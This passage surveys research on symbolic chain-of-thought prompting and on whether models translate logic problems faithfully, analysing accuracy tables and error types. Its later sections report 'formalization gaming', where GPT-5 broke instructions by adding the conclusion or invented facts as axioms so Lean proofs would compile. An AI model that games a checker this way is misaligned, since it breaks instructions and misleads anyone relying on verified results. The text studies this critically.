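The conclusion to test is TakeUmbrella(Today). The phrase "might rain" in the first sentence has become WillRain in the formula. Read strictly, the formula applies only on days when it will rain, and the forecast doesn't establish that. The model can reach the intended answer only by treating "might" and "will" as the same. This may be harmless here, but the second test should catch this kind of difference.

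The other change in HBLR is the direction of reasoning. SymbCoT works forward from the premises, and when Li and colleagues removed the unnecessary steps from its correct solutions on FOLIO, only 57 percent of the tokens remained. HBLR begins with the conclusion as a hypothesis, H, and asks what would support it:

1. From H and the premises, the model writes an intermediate result Z.
2. If Z contradicts the premises or H, the answer is False.
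3. If Z supports them, the answer is True.
4. Otherwise Z becomes the new hypothesis, and the process repeats. After k rounds without a result, the answer is Unknown.

In the umbrella problem, H is TakeUmbrella(Today). H follows from the first premise if it will rain today and I am going out. The third premise establishes that I am going out, and the forecast is meant to establish that it will rain, so the answer is True. The model doesn't need to look at premises unrelated to umbrellas.

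But the loop combines two kinds of argument: proving H by working backwards, which requires Z to be *sufficient* for H, and refuting H by contradiction, which requires Z to *follow from* H. Suppose the forecast had ruled out rain. Working backwards, the model would write that it will rain today, find that this contradicts the forecast, and answer False. The correct answer would be Unknown, because I might take an umbrella for another reason, such as strong sun. Li and colleagues do not specify how Z must relate to H, so the model has to keep track of the difference itself. They have it review each step and rebuild the argument if it finds an error, which might catch such a case. Reaching the limit of k rounds is also a weak basis for answering Unknown, for the same reason as in SymbCoT.

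### Half-symbolic explanations

Ordinary problems are often too untidy for first-order logic. *Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Quasi-Symbolic Abstractions* (Ranaldi, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) proposed formalizing only what matters to the solution. Its method, QuaSAR, mainly targets mathematics, science questions and reading comprehension, not logic puzzles.

A single prompt takes the model through four stages. In *abstraction*, it picks out the relevant predicates, variables and constants. In *formalisation*, it restates the problem in a mixture of symbols and English. In *explanation*, it solves the restated problem step by step, and in *answering*, it gives the result in a set format. For the cafeteria question from the first section, a model might write s for the 23 apples at the start, u for the 20 used and b for the 6 bought, with no need to define an apple or a cafeteria.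 It would restate the question as the value of s − u + b, explain that using apples reduces the stock and buying them increases it, and answer 9.

Ranaldi and colleagues hope that symbols will make the model less sensitive to a problem's subject matter. A model may accept a bad argument because its conclusion sounds true, or be misled by what it knows about the things in the question. Replacing those things with letters leaves the pattern of the argument, which can be the same for very different subjects. PrOntoQA's made-up words, such as "jompus" and "wumpus", serve a similar purpose, but they are already in the test questions, whereas in QuaSAR the model has to remove the familiar content itself. The model also has to decide what is relevant, and if it leaves out a condition at the first stage, it may not recover it later.

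Large models could follow these instructions well, but small ones benefited much less. Ranaldi and colleagues therefore used large models to write solutions in the QuaSAR format and trained small models on them. Before training, they discarded every solution with a wrong final answer, which removed about half. Solutions with an invalid step could still remain in the training data if their final answer was right.

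### What enforces the rules

In Pan and colleagues' system, a program applies the rules of inference. In *VeriCoT*, the model writes the chain and a solver checks the steps. SymbCoT, Symbolic-Aided CoT, HBLR and QuaSAR have no such program, so the model follows the rules to the extent that its training, instructions and examples lead it to.

SymbCoT prompts the model to use the rules of first-order logic and to name the rule behind each step. The prompt lists some rules but allows others, and no software checks whether the named rule matches the step. In the cartoon puzzle, the model derives Yellow(ben) → Simpsons(ben) and attributes it to modus ponens. This is universal instantiation, which applies a statement about everything to one particular thing. Modus ponens would need the fact that Ben is yellow. The step is valid, but the sample Verifier output also approves the wrong name.

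The Verifier can also introduce errors if its instructions are wrong. In the prompts for ProofWriter and FOLIO, Xu and colleagues tell it to read a comma between two adjectives as "or". "All red, rough things are big" then becomes a rule about everything that is red or rough, although in ordinary English it covers only things that are both. A model that followed this instruction carefully would replace a correct formula with an incorrect one.

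For constraint puzzles, the Solver prompt is even looser. It tells the model that there is only one right answer and to choose the "most likely" option, which permits a guess. The worked example for AR-LSAT is itself close to a guess. Three girls and four boys share five lockers, and the question assumes that each of the first three lockers has a girl. The sample solution argues that Juan, who must share with a girl, could be in locker 4 or 5, so he does not have to be in locker 1. He can't be in either, because all three girls are in the first three lockers. The solution then concludes that Juan must be in locker 1, which is correct but contradicts its own argument.

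Symbolic-Aided CoT looks more like a computer program, but nothing executes it. The model has learned to write "F" before an inference, and it writes "Validate" before the answer. The only conventional software in the process splits and numbers the sentences. The numbering lets a person trace each inference to its source, but it didn't stop the model from using Rule14 backwards.

HBLR uses fixed rules to test sentence structure and determine which sentences the model may translate, but not to assess whether a deduction is valid. The model itself checks whether a formula matches its sentence, whether Z contradicts a premise and whether a step needs correcting. QuaSAR relies only on the prompt or, for the small models, on patterns learned from the training solutions.

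How well this works depends partly on how much formal reasoning a model has learned. *Matrix as Plan*, a paper on structured logical reasoning, argues that collections of text contain few formal deduction rules (*Matrix as Plan* (2026)). If so, the examples in the prompt matter a great deal, and so do the mistakes in SymbCoT's examples. Xu and colleagues suggest combining SymbCoT with an external solver in future work. They expect the model to make up for information lost in translation, and the solver's exhaustive search to find reasoning paths that the model misses.

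## Does reasoning in symbols give more accurate answers?

With the language models of 2023, it usually did. Xu and colleagues tested SymbCoT on two OpenAI models, gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 and gpt-4-0613. They compared it with direct answers, ordinary chains of thought, and Logic-LM, the solver-based system of Pan and colleagues. GPT-4 got these percentages of the questions right:

| Test set | Direct answer | Ordinary chain | Logic-LM | SymbCoT |
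|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 77.40 | 98.79 | 83.20 | 99.60 |
| ProofWriter | 52.67 | 68.11 | 79.66 | 82.50 |
| FOLIO | 69.11 | 70.58 | 78.92 | 83.33 |
| LogicalDeduction | 71.33 | 75.25 | 87.63 | 93.00 |
| AR-LSAT | 33.33 | 35.06 | 43.04 | 43.91 |

SymbCoT has the best score in every row, but some of its leads are small. It beat Logic-LM by nine questions out of 204 on FOLIO and by two out of about 230 on AR-LSAT. Its lead over ordinary chain-of-thought is more convincing, at 26 questions on FOLIO and about 86 of the 600 on ProofWriter.

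GPT-3.5 benefited less. On FOLIO, it scored 57.84 percent with SymbCoT, one question better than with ordinary chains and well below its 62.74 percent with Logic-LM. A weak model may be able to write usable formulas but not reason from them. Li and colleagues give this explanation for a similar result on LogicalDeduction, where GPT-3.5 scored 69 percent with a solver and 50 percent with their method, HBLR.

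Xu and colleagues also split GPT-4's ProofWriter results by the depth of the proof. SymbCoT's gain over ordinary chain-of-thought grew with depth. It was 13.7 points on the shallowest problems, then 18.1, 19.7 and 20.6, and finally 22.3 on the deepest, which need five steps. We would expect this if symbols make each step a little more reliable. A model that gets 95 percent of its steps right will complete a five-step proof without error 77 percent of the time, and one that gets 98 percent right will do so 90 percent of the time. A gap of three points per step becomes a gap of thirteen points over the whole proof. But the overall gain on ProofWriter in the main results is only 14.4 points, which is lower than the gain at every depth except the shallowest. Either most of the questions were shallow or the depth analysis used different ones.

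### Which part of SymbCoT helps

Xu and colleagues removed roles and reran GPT-4 to find out what each role contributes. They always removed the Planner and Solver together because the Solver needs a plan.

| Test set | No roles | Translator only | Translator, Planner, Solver | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 77.40 | 98.60 | 99.00 | 99.60 |
| ProofWriter | 52.70 | 55.80 | 82.67 | 82.50 |
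| FOLIO | 69.10 | 68.70 | 76.47 | 83.32 |
| LogicalDeduction | 71.30 | 73.00 | 88.67 | 93.00 |
| AR-LSAT | 33.30 | 39.13 | 40.43 | 41.30 |

On average, the Translator adds 6.3 points and the Planner and Solver add 10.4, but the averages are misleading. Two thirds of the Translator's contribution comes from PrOntoQA, where ordinary chains of thought do just as well. On FOLIO, translating the problem and then answering immediately is no better than answering without formulas.

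The Verifier's effect is just as uneven. It adds about 7 points on FOLIO and 4 on LogicalDeduction, but on ProofWriter the model got one more question right without it. The prompt may be part of the reason, since its worked example for ProofWriter shows the Verifier approving a wrong answer, "Unknown".

SymbCoT's AR-LSAT score is 43.91 in the main results but 41.30 here, a difference of six questions. With the lower score, SymbCoT would have come second to Logic-LM.

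The experiment also lacks the most useful comparison, a model that plans, solves and verifies entirely in English. Without it, we can't tell whether the gain came from the formulas, from making a plan, or from working in four rounds instead of one. Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison on HBLR, which normally translates only the clearest sentences into formulas. This selective version beat an all-English version by 7.2 points on average and an all-formula version by 4.7, so using formulas throughout was only about 2.5 points better than using English throughout. Reasoning backwards instead of forwards added 5.7 points, so the order of reasoning mattered more in HBLR than the choice between all English and all formulas.

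### An execution rate of 100 percent

Xu and colleagues report that SymbCoT's execution rate, the share of problems whose symbolic expressions run successfully, is up to 100 percent and on average 17.7 points above Logic-LM's. On AR-LSAT, the gain over Logic-LM was 67.4 points. Some summaries mistake this gain for Logic-LM's own rate, which would have been about 32.6 percent if SymbCoT's was 100.

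Execution rate is informative for a system with a solver, because Z3 either accepts a set of constraints or returns an error. SymbCoT has no component that can return an error, so it would score 100 percent even if its formulas were malformed and all its deductions were wrong. The score shows that SymbCoT always produces an answer, which is useful when the alternative fails to execute on two problems in three. However, on AR-LSAT, SymbCoT's execution rate was 67 points higher while its accuracy was less than one point higher.

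Wang and colleagues avoid this confusion by measuring two things. The execution rate, r, is the share of problems for which the solver accepts the formulas, and the execution accuracy, e, is the share of right answers among those. When the solver rejects the formulas, their system guesses at random among the k options, so we should expect an overall accuracy of

r × e + (1 − r) / k.

Even e can be too generous as a measure of the formulas, because a wrong formula sometimes leads to the right answer.

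Raising the execution rate can lower accuracy. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* describes a preliminary test in which the model received the prover's error messages and tried again. As in an earlier experiment by Pan and colleagues, the prover accepted more formulas but accuracy fell, because more of the accepted formulas had the wrong meaning.

### Later tests on ordinary models

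Li and colleagues compared SymbCoT with other methods again and reported lower GPT-4 scores for it than the original paper did: 78.19 percent on FOLIO instead of 83.33, 79.34 on ProofWriter instead of 82.50, and 37.19 on AR-LSAT instead of 43.91. Several other figures match the original to the second decimal place, so their table probably mixes new runs with old results.

In these results, Logic-LM beats SymbCoT on ProofWriter, LogicalDeduction and AR-LSAT, and loses on FOLIO and PrOntoQA. Li and colleagues separately ran formulas from SymbCoT's translator through solvers, and got the same five GPT-4 scores they list for Logic-LM. The comparison therefore seems to be between a model and a solver working from the same kind of translation. Their average scores are nearly the same, at 77.0 percent for the model and 77.3 percent for the solver.

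Symbolic-Aided CoT, a single-prompt method from Nguyen and colleagues, raised the ProofWriter score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 57.83 to 78.67 percent, and that of Qwen3-14B from 62.67 to 77.00. The gains were about 5 points on LogicalDeduction and about 1 on PrOntoQA. Much of the improvement on ProofWriter came from questions whose answer was Uncertain, which Qwen3-8B had often labeled True or False with ordinary chain-of-thought.

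On FOLIO, the method did slightly worse than ordinary chains with Qwen3-8B and much worse with Qwen3-14B, where accuracy fell from 74.02 to 65.20 percent. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the models' use of their knowledge of the world in ordinary chains. In a problem about the tennis player Djokovic, the ordinary chain used the facts that he is famous and an athlete, which were not among the premises, while the symbolic format restricted the model to the stated rules.

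The baseline in these tests also looks weak. Nguyen and colleagues report that their method made the 8B model about as good as the 32B one, with a score of 78.67 percent on ProofWriter. But Wang and colleagues got 90.2 percent from Qwen3-32B with an ordinary chain of thought and no examples. Some Qwen models have a reasoning mode that can be turned on or off, which might explain the difference.

The robustness study comes closer to testing the effect of formulas alone. It used five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and compared four main approaches: answering directly, ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, writing formulas and then an answer (called ScratchPad), and LINC, in which the model only translates the problem into formulas and Prover9 determines the answer. The model attempted each problem ten times, and the most common answer counted.

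The test used 81 FOLIO problems, each in two versions. The second version replaced important nouns with implausible ones but kept the logic the same, so a model that reasons from the premises should do equally well on both. Average accuracy over the five models fell from 89.9 to 80.2 percent with ordinary chains, from 88.1 to 75.3 with ScratchPad, and from 87.7 to 62.5 with direct answers. With LINC it hardly changed, from 65.4 to 64.0, but LINC was less accurate than ordinary chains even on the altered problems.

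ScratchPad's result agrees with SymbCoT's ablation, in which translation alone didn't help on FOLIO. But ScratchPad isn't a complete symbolic chain of thought, because the model writes no deductions between the formulas and the answer.

On FOLIO's full set of 204 questions, ordinary chains were more accurate than LINC with all five models, by 3 to 20 points. A variant called NSCoT, which has the model explain each translation in English before writing the formula, narrowed the gap but was still less accurate than ordinary chains with every model.

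### Do reasoning models still benefit?

Li and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, alongside DeepSeek-V3, which isn't one. These are the averages of their scores on the five test sets:

| Method | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain | 69.1 | 68.9 | 88.4 |
| Logic-LM | 77.3 | 74.7 | 80.5 |
| SymbCoT | 77.0 | 79.0 | 88.2 |
| HBLR | 83.1 | 82.7 | 94.7 |

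SymbCoT scored 10 points higher than ordinary chains on V3, but the advantage disappeared on R1. Li and colleagues suggest that once a model reasons well, translating everything into symbols may introduce enough noise to cancel the benefit. This fits the results on FOLIO and AR-LSAT, where the English is varied and SymbCoT scored 8.5 and 6 points lower than ordinary chains. It scored higher on ProofWriter and LogicalDeduction, whose sentences are easier to translate.

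But even those two wins are doubtful. Li and colleagues report that R1 with an ordinary chain scored 86.27 percent on ProofWriter and 86.45 on LogicalDeduction. Wang and colleagues, testing DeepSeek's reasoning model with their own prompt, got 96.87 and 100. SymbCoT's scores on R1, 88.34 and 99.03, are lower than Wang's on both tests. HBLR's 6-point lead over ordinary chains, measured by its own designers, may also be partly due to the weaker baseline.

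"Without symbols" is also hard to define for a reasoning model. In their "direct" condition, Li and colleagues ask for an answer with no intermediate reasoning, but R1 normally thinks at length before replying. R1 scored 88.13 percent on FOLIO in this condition, higher than its score with SymbCoT.

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much this can distort a comparison. They asked Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off, to give only the final answer to competition mathematics problems, but it wrote long replies to 79 percent of them. Chain-of-thought prompting improved accuracy by 2.7 points over these answers, and by 16.0 points over answers that the experimenters began for the model and stopped after a few words. They did not test symbolic prompts, but the same problem arises there, because a reasoning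 model that has already solved a puzzle in its thinking may gain nothing from writing formulas in its reply.

A test on newer models suggests that structure alone does little to improve accuracy. In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) asked five models, including Grok 4.3 and GPT-5 Nano, to write a proof tree, which is a list of claims in English that each cite the premises and earlier claims supporting them. On FOLIO, the models' final answers were right 82.4 percent of the time on average with proof trees and 80.9 percent with short ordinary chains. On ProverQA, a set of generated problems that take six to nine steps, both methods scored 65.0 percent.

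Canoğlu and Qara then had Prover9 check each claim. Where the model had answered Uncertain, the prover tried to finish the proof from the premises and the claims it had accepted. This raised average accuracy to 88.4 percent on FOLIO and 78.8 percent on ProverQA. Across four test sets, it corrected 326 answers and made 19 correct ones wrong. The models had often found useful intermediate results but stopped too early.

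### Where a solver is still better

A solver barely improves strong models' accuracy on short proofs. Pan and colleagues had earlier reported that GPT-4 scored about 12 points higher with a solver than with ordinary chains of thought on ProofWriter and LogicalDeduction. But in Wang and colleagues' comparison, which gave every system only one attempt, a solver raised the average score of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.63 points and DeepSeek's reasoning model by 0.36, and lowered that of GPT-5 by 0.13 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.25.

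On longer artificial problems, the solver pulled ahead:

| Steps in the proof | Ordinary chain | With solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3 | 96.0 |
| 3–5 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| 6–9 | 78.7 | 84.0 |
| 10–13 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| 14–17 | 59.3 | 73.7 |

Wang and colleagues caution that generating the problems from formal logic may have favored the solver, so they regard its advantage here as an upper bound. A solver also works only if the model can write its notation. GPT-5-nano scored 98.8 percent on ProofWriter with ordinary chain-of-thought and 45.0 percent with a solver.

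The amount of searching matters as well as the number of steps. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) uses puzzles that require working out features such as the owner, colour and pet of each house in a row. Six houses with six features have (6!)⁶, or about 10¹⁷, possible arrangements. A solver tries a value, backs up when it leads to a contradiction, and tries another. On the hard puzzles, GPT-4o got 8.9 percent right with an ordinary chain of thought and 62.1 percent when it followed one worked example to write Python constraints for a solver.

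On EntailmentBank, where the model has to combine everyday facts into a short argument, ordinary chain-of-thought scored 81.8 percent and the solver scored 27.4 percent. The formal program often lacked some fact that the English left implicit. GPT-4o is an old model, but it is probably still useful to distinguish solvers, which are good at large searches through explicit rules, from models, which are good at supplying what a text leaves unsaid.

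### Why accuracy says little about faithfulness

Suppose that a share s of a model's chains are sound, meaning that they translate the problem correctly and reach their answer by valid steps. All of these end in the right answer, provided the answer key is correct. Of the other chains, some share g will end in the right answer anyway. The accuracy is then

s + (1 − s) × g.

SymbCoT answers 83.33 percent of FOLIO questions correctly, but we can't work out from this how many of its chains are sound, because a flawed chain can still reach the right answer. If sound chains are always right and flawed ones are right a third of the time, as with blind guessing among three options, then 75 percent of the chains are sound. If flawed chains are right 69 percent of the time, which is GPT-4's accuracy without a chain, only 46 percent are sound. The true rate for flawed chains is probably below 69 percent,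 since they are likely to be more common on harder questions, but we can't calculate it from accuracy alone. The rise from 70.58 percent with ordinary chains doesn't show that more chains are sound either. The share of sound chains could have stayed at 40 percent while the share of flawed chains reaching the right answer rose from 51 to 72 percent.

Scoring by accuracy can even favour the wrong behaviour. The ordinary chain of thought benefited from the facts about Djokovic that the problem did not supply, so a method that used only the premises could score lower.

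A model can also get a problem right by giving up and answering Undetermined. On Wang and colleagues' longest problems, models using ordinary chains of thought got 94 percent right when the answer was Undetermined, but only 43 percent when it was True and 29 percent when it was False. Many of the correct Undetermined answers may have come from models that had lost track of the reasoning.

The connection with causal faithfulness is even weaker. GPT-4 answered 141 FOLIO questions correctly when asked directly and 170 with SymbCoT, so the procedure must have changed the answer to at least 29 questions. This is some evidence that the written work affects the answers, but the effect could come from the formulas or from some other part of the text. For the questions GPT-4 could already answer, it may have used a shortcut and written a proof that had no effect on its answer.

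LINC shows that a system can also be causally faithful but inaccurate. Its answers depend entirely on its formulas, yet it scored well below ordinary chain-of-thought.

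## Does the translation into logic keep to the input?

LINC's low scores can't be due to bad deductions, because Prover9 does the deducing. The errors are mostly in the formulas that the language model gives it. A prover shows that a conclusion follows from some premises, whatever the formulas are about. Only the translation connects a symbol such as Hawk with hawks. If we replace Hawk with Penguin and Lands with Flies throughout the hawk puzzle from the first section, the proof that not all birds land becomes a proof that not all birds fly, and every step is still valid.

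A good translation should turn valid arguments into provable statements and invalid arguments into unprovable ones, but it should also preserve what the arguments say. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, imagine a translator that writes "0 = 0" for every valid argument and "0 = 1" for every invalid one. Its output would always have the right truth value but keep nothing else of the original.

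### How a translation can go wrong

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, sort translation errors into four groups. They took the mistranslations from earlier studies of how students and language models translate single sentences. They added the other groups because a model that writes a whole set of premises, or axioms, can also make mistakes about what belongs in the set.

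| Group | Error | The text means | The model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | Wrong connective | P → Q | P ∧ Q |
| | Wrong negation | ¬P | P |
| | Wrong quantifier | ∀x P(x) | ∃x P(x) |
| | Wrong direction | P → Q | Q → P |
| | Wrong scope | ∀x (P(x) → Q(x)) | (∀x P(x)) → Q(x) |
| | Wrong predicate | Likes(a, b) | Loves(a, b) |
| | Wrong entity | P(dog) | P(cat) |
| | Wrong argument order | R(a, b) | R(b, a) |
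| Fabrication | Fabricated axiom | nothing about P | P |
| | Conclusion as axiom | Q is to be proved | Q, as a premise |
| Omission | Missing axiom | P | nothing |
| | Dropped antecedent | ∀x (P(x) → Q(x)) | ∀x Q(x) |
| Contradiction | Induced contradiction | P | P and ¬P |

Some mistakes from earlier sections fit this table. Reading the comma in "red, rough things" as "or" gives a wrong connective, and turning "might rain" into WillRain gives a wrong predicate.

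A fabricated axiom can only make more statements provable, because adding a premise never invalidates an existing proof. A model that adds one may therefore answer True or False when it should answer Unknown. A missing axiom can make fewer statements provable, so it tends to produce a wrong Unknown. Dropping an antecedent works like a fabrication, although Kim and colleagues list it as an omission, because "everything is Q" is a stronger claim than "every P is Q". A contradiction is the most damaging error because P and ¬P together entail every statement, including both the conclusion and its negation.

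A faithful translation into logic sometimes has to include what the writer meant but didn't state. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." The empty set is compact but has no point where a function could reach a maximum, so the formal version needs the condition that the set is not empty. Mathematicians take this condition for granted, so leaving it out of the translation counts as an error even though the English doesn't mention it. In a pilot study for the same paper, 19 percent of one system's translations of graduate-level analysis differed in meaning from the original.

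### What SymbCoT gets from the English

Xu and colleagues examined FOLIO problems that an external solver had wrongly answered Unknown. The translation had lost essential information in 40.7 percent of them and introduced wrong information in 14.8 percent, for a total of 55.6 percent. These percentages match 11, 4 and 15 problems out of 27, so the analysis probably covered a few dozen cases at most.

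*LINC* (2023), which introduced the method of that name, identifies two ways formulas can lose information in its error analysis. Sometimes the English leaves something obvious unsaid and the model doesn't add it. Other times the model chooses its symbols badly. In one case, GPT-4 described a man with a single predicate, NaziGermanPolitician, so a prover couldn't infer that he was German or a politician.

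Xu and colleagues report that SymbCoT reduces the errors from lost and wrong information by 73.3 percent, which would be 11 of the 15. They argue that the model can correct each formula using the English beside it, but their example suggests that the reduction may have a different explanation.

In the example, books contain knowledge, a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and a person who gains knowledge becomes smarter. Harry read the book *Walden*. Is Harry smarter than before? The formulas are

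- ∀x (Book(x) → Contains(x, knowledge))
- ∀x ∀y (Person(x) ∧ Reads(x, y) → Gains(x, knowledge))
- ∀x (Person(x) ∧ Gains(x, knowledge) → Smarter(x))
- Reads(harry, walden)

The right answer is True, but Prover9 returns Uncertain because no formula states that Harry is a person. If we add Person(harry), the second formula gives Gains(harry, knowledge) and the third gives Smarter(harry).

SymbCoT answers True. Its chain starts with the fact that *Walden* is a book, which comes from the English. The proof doesn't need this fact, because the second formula has lost the condition that y is a book. The chain then goes from Reads(harry, walden) to Gains(harry, knowledge) without establishing that Harry is a person. The model took a step that the formulas don't support, instead of repairing them, and still reached the right answer, presumably because anyone reading the story would assume that Harry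 is a person.

The model can therefore also use the English text to answer without relying on the formulas. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* defines a chain as *complete* if the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once we know the chain. The formulas about Harry are incomplete in this sense, because the answer follows from the story but not from the formulas.

This makes the 73.3 percent hard to interpret. Because the model has the text beside the formulas, it could reach the right answer either by using the English to correct its formulas or by ignoring them and inferring from the story that reading had made Harry smarter. If the model had added Person(harry) to its premises, a reader could at least have checked the addition against the story.

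### Do models bend the translation to get a proof?

A model that writes both the axioms and the proof could choose axioms that make the proof easy, and a proof checker would accept the result. Kim and colleagues call this *formalization gaming*. They count an unfaithful translation as gaming if it allows a proof that a faithful translation would not, whether or not the model intended this.

Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, a set of yes-or-no questions that take three to five steps. They ran every condition three times. The models wrote their axioms and proofs in Lean 4, a programming language whose kernel, a small trusted program, checks every proof. When the code failed to compile, the model received the error messages and tried again, up to three attempts in all.

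In the one-pass conditions, the model wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof together:

- *Baseline*: the model chose between True, False and Uncertain.
- *Directed*: the model received each problem twice, once with instructions to prove the statement True and once to prove it False. It could also report failure.
- *Nudged*: the same, with a hint that "a straightforward literal translation" might not be enough. The prompt also left out the example of a model reporting failure.

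Trying to prove both a statement and its negation is a simple test of the translation. If the premises are consistent, a faithful translation allows at most one of these proofs, so if both succeed, either a translation or the problem itself is flawed.

Between 87 and 99 percent of the one-pass outputs compiled, and Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. When a model couldn't find a proof, it usually reported the failure. In the baseline condition, the models answered Uncertain 27 to 43 percent of the time, and their definite answers were right 94 to 98 percent of the time. When the instructions named a direction, the models reported failure in 40 to 76 percent of cases.

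Kim and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, compare the axioms with the English for 124 wrong definite answers. It classified 95 of the translations as faithful. A faithful translation can still lead to a wrong answer if the problem is faulty, and the researchers found eight faulty problems in FOLIO, seven of them with contradictory premises. In one story, James both works in the lab and does not work in the lab. After they excluded these eight, zero to four FOLIO problems per model and condition had proofs in both directions.

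The hint did have some effect. The judge found 17 unfaithful translations among 49 errors in the nudged condition, compared with 12 among 75 in the other two. Most often, the model had added common knowledge that the premises didn't state. It had assumed the conclusion only twice. These numbers are small, and they come mostly from wrong answers. A mistranslation that led to the right answer would go unnoticed unless it was in the sample of correct answers that Kim and colleagues also checked.

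### Separating translation from proof

Kim and colleagues also had the model finish the translation before it began the proof, which might be expected to make the translation more faithful. In Stage 1, the model wrote the axioms and the theorem, with a placeholder for the proof. In Stage 2, it received this code along with the English and had to fill in the proof without changing anything else.

Accuracy on FOLIO fell from 85.3 to 69.9 percent for GPT-5 and from 86.6 to 76.4 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Over three runs, GPT-5 gave definite answers to Uncertain problems 90 times, compared with 13 in the baseline.

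GPT-5 also disobeyed the instruction to leave the axioms alone. In 107 of 909 runs, it added at least one. Kim and colleagues set aside two of these because the problems were faulty, and had the judge classify the other 105:

| What GPT-5 added | Runs |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge missing from the premises | 17 |
| An invented fact | 13 |
| An axiom that caused a contradiction | 12 |
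| Some other error | 2 |
| Nothing unfaithful | 2 |

GPT-5 seems to have added axioms as a last resort. It did so in 88 problems, and in 73 of those it added an axiom in some runs but not in others. It needed an average of 2.06 attempts to produce the proof in the runs where it added one, compared with 1.31 in the others.

The experiment's design probably encouraged this. The right answer to 131 of the 203 FOLIO problems is False or Uncertain, so for those problems a faithful version of the theorem cannot be proved from the axioms. Yet in Stage 2, Kim and colleagues told GPT-5 to produce a valid proof without changing the theorem, and gave it only an example of success. GPT-5 could answer Uncertain, but it couldn't revise the translation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction may have led to some of the fabrications. In 26 runs GPT-5 replaced the theorem with its negation,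 which is also against the instructions but is sensible when the statement is False.

DeepSeek-R1 altered the axioms in only two runs. When it went wrong, it had usually done so in Stage 1.

### Medals in Tokyo

Case 177, from FOLIO, shows the difference between the two models. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo. The conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games, which took place in Tokyo, and the answer key gives True. Read strictly, the premise is about a place and the conclusion about an event, so a proof needs a rule to connect them:

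heldIn(e, l) ∧ wonAt(c, l) → wonAt(c, e)

In words, if event e took place in location l and country c won the most medals in l, then c won the most medals at e. This rule is not among the premises.

GPT-5 kept the distinction, translating the premise as WonMostMedalsInLocation(US, Tokyo) and the conclusion as WonMostMedalsInEvent(US, LastOlympics). In Stage 2, it could not derive the conclusion from the premise. It added the conclusion itself as an axiom rather than adding the missing rule, and the proof compiled. It still answered Uncertain, acknowledging that the axiom was illegitimate.

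DeepSeek-R1 translated both the premise and the conclusion as wonMostMedals(US, lastOlympic). In its Stage 1 reasoning, it wrote that this reading "would make the theorem trivial", but it used the reading anyway. Because the two formulas were identical, the proof was immediate and the model answered True.

One could defend this translation, since in a story about the last Olympics, "in Tokyo" most likely means "at the Tokyo Games". But the conclusion then depends entirely on the translation, and the inference from place to event never appears as a step that anyone could check. The missing rule matters because Tokyo has hosted the summer Olympics twice, so a country could have won the most medals at one of those Games and not the other.

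The scoring in this case is perverse because DeepSeek-R1 gets credit for its answer, while GPT-5 gets none despite its more careful translation and honest report. GPT-5's fabrication is also much easier to detect. A program that compares the two stages will find the extra axiom, but it would find nothing in DeepSeek-R1's output, where Stage 2 left the axioms unchanged. Detecting DeepSeek-R1's problem requires comparing the axioms with the English, and Claude Opus 4.5 missed it when making that comparison.

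It also missed Case 41, a one-pass FOLIO problem. The conclusion mentions "a design by Max", meaning one that Max created, but DeepSeek-R1 translated this with the predicate Adores, which makes it a design that Max loves. The model's reasoning described the designs as "adored by Max" and arrived at Uncertain, but it then answered True. The correct answer was False. Formulas and proofs can look normal after such a substitution, and this one went undetected even though the changed meaning was written out in the model's reasoning.

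Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand, using FOLIO's own formulas for reference. They found that the judge had missed six errors and had wrongly flagged some formulas that were logically equivalent to the correct ones. Since they don't report how many of the 50 translations were unfaithful, we can't calculate what share of them the judge misses.

Translating a sentence more than once might catch some errors. The same model translated "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" with ∃x in one run and ∀x in another. The two formulas are not equivalent, so at least one is wrong. But repetition would not catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

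### When a solver accepts the wrong problem

Other studies have measured how often a specification is acceptable but wrong. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tests eight systems that translate mathematical statements into Lean, including an agent that can use Lean's error messages. Of the agent's translations, 87.2 percent compiled, but only 57.7 percent both compiled and had the right meaning. By human labels, translation errors account for 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between the two figures, and the model judging meaning wrongly rejected some of the rest. The agent's gap was the largest of the eight, and the smallest was 1.3 points. Lean's error messages improved both compilation and meaning, but nearly half of the additional translations that compiled had the wrong meaning.

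Translators can also hide mistakes that a check of the chain of thought should catch. Cornish and colleagues altered correct steps from mathematical solutions to make them invalid, then checked whether the formal versions could be proved. In one example, x satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Kimina, a model trained for formalization, correctly treated x as a real number in the original step. After the researchers changed a number elsewhere in the step, Kimina declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies the equation, so the premises became contradictory and Lean could prove the false conclusion. All four specially trained translators they tested often made invalid steps provable, and those best at translating correct steps did so most. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 did so much less.

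In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model is trained to produce output that a solver accepts. Their tasks come from PlanBench, a collection of planning problems such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. The model describes the available actions, the starting situation and the goal in PDDL, a formal language for planning, and the solver, Fast Downward, looks for a plan. If the model leaves out part of the goal, the solver may find a plan more easily, but it can't detect that the plan doesn't do what the user asked.

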